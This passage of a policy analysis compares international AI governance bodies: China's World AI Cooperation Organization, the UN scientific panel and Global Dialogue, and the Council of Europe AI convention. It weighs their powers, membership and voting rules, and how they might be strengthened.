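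Because AI models can be copied, a late start would limit an AI agency more than it limited the IAEA. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, but it could still count the world's plutonium and it did useful work. An AI agency that opened equally late could count the chips, but it could not recover the models that people had already copied.

The sceptics' case is therefore strongest against Christoph's plan for one organisation to control most AGI work, which has a similar reach to the Baruch Plan and would meet the same resistance from great powers. It is weaker against Belfield's limits on chip exports, because Signore Galilei considers that kind of partial enforcement more feasible. Export limits would work best before a dangerous model exists.

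## Do the AI bodies that states have already created have any federal features?

Governments created AI bodies faster than they created the IAEA, but the new bodies are much weaker. The main ones are China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI, and the Council of Europe's AI convention. None of them is known to have the power to license models, inspect data centres or give orders to companies, so nearly all authority stays with national governments.

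### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. A foreign ministry official said that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

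Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership, according to the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

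The United States and its main Western allies stayed out of WAICO. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings commentary, summarises a private meeting of AI policy specialists held a week after the signing. Speakers described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries took part, which seems harsh, since African countries made up more than a third of the original signatories.

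China's official announcements summarise the agreement without giving its detailed rules. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists subjects the agreement covers, including the organisation's structure, decision-making procedures and membership, but not the rules on any of them. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), by which China ratified the agreement, is a single sentence with no treaty text attached. The announcements therefore don't show how members vote, how a country leaves, or how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect.

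They are clearer about WAICO's purpose. Its first priority is to help developing countries use AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It would also match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards as another of WAICO's functions.

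CCTV News also assures governments that joining WAICO will not affect their cooperation with other countries or place unnecessary limits on their AI development. The first assurance matters to a country like Kazakhstan, which signed the agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The second probably makes WAICO easier to join, but a body meant to prevent dangerous training would have to impose limits that some members considered unnecessary.

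China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), making China the first member to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November. Its decree requires the foreign ministry to notify China's government (Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*), which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined. WAICO was still being set up that month.

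### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 through a resolution published in Russian as *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). The resolution is not a treaty, so governments did not have to ratify it, and supporting it did not oblige them to regulate AI.

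The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. They serve for three years as individual experts, not as representatives of their governments. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The panel assesses existing research in a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. It cannot make a company hand over test results or let anyone into a data centre, so it relies on published research and whatever developers choose to share.

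In its first report, presented in July 2026, the panel found that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It also warned that AI agents are quickly becoming able to do longer software tasks, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. Tanner and colleagues explain that the chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. This restraint may help the panel keep the trust of rival governments, but it leaves others to decide how to respond to its findings.

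That discussion takes place in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The agenda covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. UN Secretary-General Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. He also wanted every AI data centre to run on renewable energy by 2030.

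The meeting mainly produced this exchange of views and the panel's report. Several participants in the Brookings discussion still considered it a partial success, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks too abstract and could not see what would come next.

In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group whose top priority was building their countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. This disagreement would also affect a stronger body. Governments hold the votes in an intergovernmental body, so it might spend most of its effort on access and training unless its charter protected the safety work.

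In November 2026, during a visit to Barbados, Guterres called for a framework with independent oversight by 2027. "Independent oversight" could mean anything from experts who comment on national policies to inspectors with a legal right to enter data centres. The UN's existing AI bodies could comment on policies with little change, but giving inspectors a right of entry would require a treaty or a binding decision of the Security Council, which the United States or China could veto. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to take up the call. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, when its present mandate ends.

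### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, is separate from the EU. It opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, as JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reports. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. The full duties apply to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government may apply the same rules or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". One country could therefore pass a detailed AI law while another relied mainly on its existing consumer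 and discrimination laws, and both might comply.

The convention exempts much of what a frontier AI treaty would cover. It does not apply to national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

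The research exemption is so wide that, if Canada were a party to the convention, the convention probably wouldn't apply to the Canadian training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP described earlier, because nobody outside the company would be using the model yet. Another government might argue that tests of a very dangerous model threatened human rights. But no international official could stop the run, and the two governments would have to settle their dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

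The convention has a "federal clause", which protects existing federations but does not create a new one. It lets a country such as Canada or the United States accept the duties in a way that respects its constitutional division of powers. The central government must carry out the duties that fall within its own powers. Where only the states or provinces can act, it must tell them about the relevant provisions and encourage them to comply. This makes it easier for federations to join, but if a province does nothing, the duties that only it can carry out go unmet there.

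Governments that join must name independent domestic bodies to oversee compliance. They must also report progress within two years, and regularly after that, to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all members. Of the three, this comes closest to jurisdictional certification. The Conference can discuss a weak report and recommend how to interpret the convention, but it does not pass or fail a country's regulators, and a country does not lose trade over a poor record.

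The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU become a party (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). In March 2026 an online encyclopedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still described the convention as not yet in force.

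### How the bodies answer the five questions

| Question | WAICO | UN panel and Dialogue | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Member governments, once the agreement is in force | Nobody | Governments that ratify it, once it is in force |
| Which powers does it hold? | Training, technology cooperation and common technical standards | Scientific reports and discussion | Reviewing national reports and recommending interpretations |
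| How do members join and leave? | China invites all countries to join; its announcements give no exit rule | Every UN member may attend the Dialogue | Negotiating countries and the EU may join; others need every party's consent; three months' notice to leave |
| Who approves members' own regulation? | China has announced no such role | Nobody | Nobody, though parties report to each other |
| How are votes shared? | China promises "sovereign equality" but its announcements give no voting rule | The Dialogue takes no binding votes | Every party must accept an amendment |

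Only WAICO might develop an unusual answer to the last question. If every founding member had one vote, China would have less than 3 per cent of them. If votes followed computing power, China would hold a majority even if every country except the United States joined. By the UN panel's figures, about a quarter of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers is outside the United States, and China has three-fifths of that quarter. On paper, equal votes would be a significant concession by China, but members that depended on Chinese technology and funding might hesitate to vote against it.

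The Council of Europe's admission rule could also deepen the division between China and the United States. China did not help negotiate the convention, so it could join only by invitation, and any existing party could block that invitation by refusing consent. The United States could ratify without the other parties' consent.

### What the United States and China want

China wants a global AI body and presents it as a service to developing countries. Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South" in the speech reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Chinese officials also say they want the UN to play a larger role. None of this commits China to foreign inspection of its companies. In the Brookings discussion, participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously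 before they saw evidence of AGI.

The United States opposes an international body with authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. In July 2026, the United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, and expressly rules out a licensing requirement. In September 2026, his administration also agreed a voluntary accord with AI companies that needs no treaty or international body.

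But the United States does organise other countries when it sees an advantage. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, including the EU and Germany. The State Department plans to fund a system, starting with a trial in Panama, that records where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from so that these goods can clear customs faster. The plan aims at trade and secure supply, but customs officers could use similar records to enforce the export limits that Belfield proposes. That would take a political decision to make AI safety a condition of access, and Pax Silica's founding declaration isn't binding.

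American allies also have reason to worry about depending on one supplier. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A global body could offer them more predictable access. WAICO offers some of them another option, but participants in the Brookings discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together turn AI governance into a contest between blocs.

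### Could any of these bodies gain stronger powers?

Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, calls for a much stronger WAICO in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), published eight days after the signing. He argues that companies will move towards the weakest regulator unless a treaty sets common minimum standards. Under his proposal, WAICO would therefore set binding safety standards for civilian AI, monitor compliance and settle disputes. It would also run a shared pool of computing power and a fund to help poorer countries get the technology.

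Huang does not expect governments to accept all this at once. He would start with a framework convention and, as agreement grew, add protocols, which are separate treaties with more specific duties. The members could create a centre for testing frontier models under one protocol and a computing consortium under another, each with its own voting rules. Companies and affected communities would have a formal voice alongside governments in an advisory council.

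The ozone treaties show how well this method can work. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed governments to share research on the ozone layer. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required them to cut the chemicals that destroy it and restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Its members now have an unusually federal power for a treaty organisation. They can tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the change binds even those that voted against it.

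Climate change is the less encouraging precedent. Governments agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and added binding targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. The ozone treaties had big advantages, since a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and the United States wanted an agreement. AI also has few leading developers, but they have no substitute that would let them stop training frontier models, and the US government opposes central control.

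WAICO could take a first step without waiting for the United States. Völkerrechtsblog points to the aviation rule that governments must notify ICAO when their practice differs from an international standard. If WAICO members agreed on standards for testing AI models and published their departures from them, other governments could see which members fell short. Audits might follow. This would require little of members at first, and it fits the work on technical standards that WAICO already plans.

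Penalties would be harder to add because much of what China offers is available to everyone. The Brookings participants suggested that China has helped other countries build their AI capacity more through open-source models than through diplomatic commitments. Governments can download those models without belonging to WAICO. China would have more leverage if it gave members chips, data centres or subsidised computing that it could withhold. But many members joined after a promise of no unnecessary restrictions, and might see a new penalty as breaking it. WAICO would also depend on China to discipline Chinese developers, much as a certification system would depend on the United States to police American ones.

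The UN has the widest membership and could start treaty negotiations without American or Chinese consent, since the General Assembly has no veto. In 2016, a majority there voted to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. An AI treaty that began the same way could set useful rules for its members but still leave out most of the world's frontier AI training.

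A more modest UN role would be easier to establish. The General Assembly could renew the Dialogue and ask the panel to recommend thresholds for dangerous models, as Stauffacher's proposal would require. The panel already plans a brief on which governance measures work. One participant in the Brookings discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's, coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. This would suit those who prefer several bodies to one, but coordination would be of little use if the two most important players refused to cooperate.

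Countries outside Europe have often joined Council of Europe treaties. The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime has about 80 parties, including the United States and Japan, and governments have added protocols to it. The parties to the AI convention could similarly write a protocol on frontier models for any willing countries. The protocol would have to cover research and development explicitly, because the main convention exempts much of it. China would probably stay out, and so might the United States, whose current government has shown little interest in binding AI rules.

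The most realistic way to begin may be for the United States and China to cooperate on a narrow problem. The Brookings participants did not expect much from the UN unless the two countries could first work together on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download, or reporting AI risks to the financial system. Neither country would have to let inspectors into a data centre under such a deal. But they would have to agree on what counts as an incident, as California and New York have begun to do for their own reporting laws, and each would have to trust the other to report an incident that embarrassed a leading national company.
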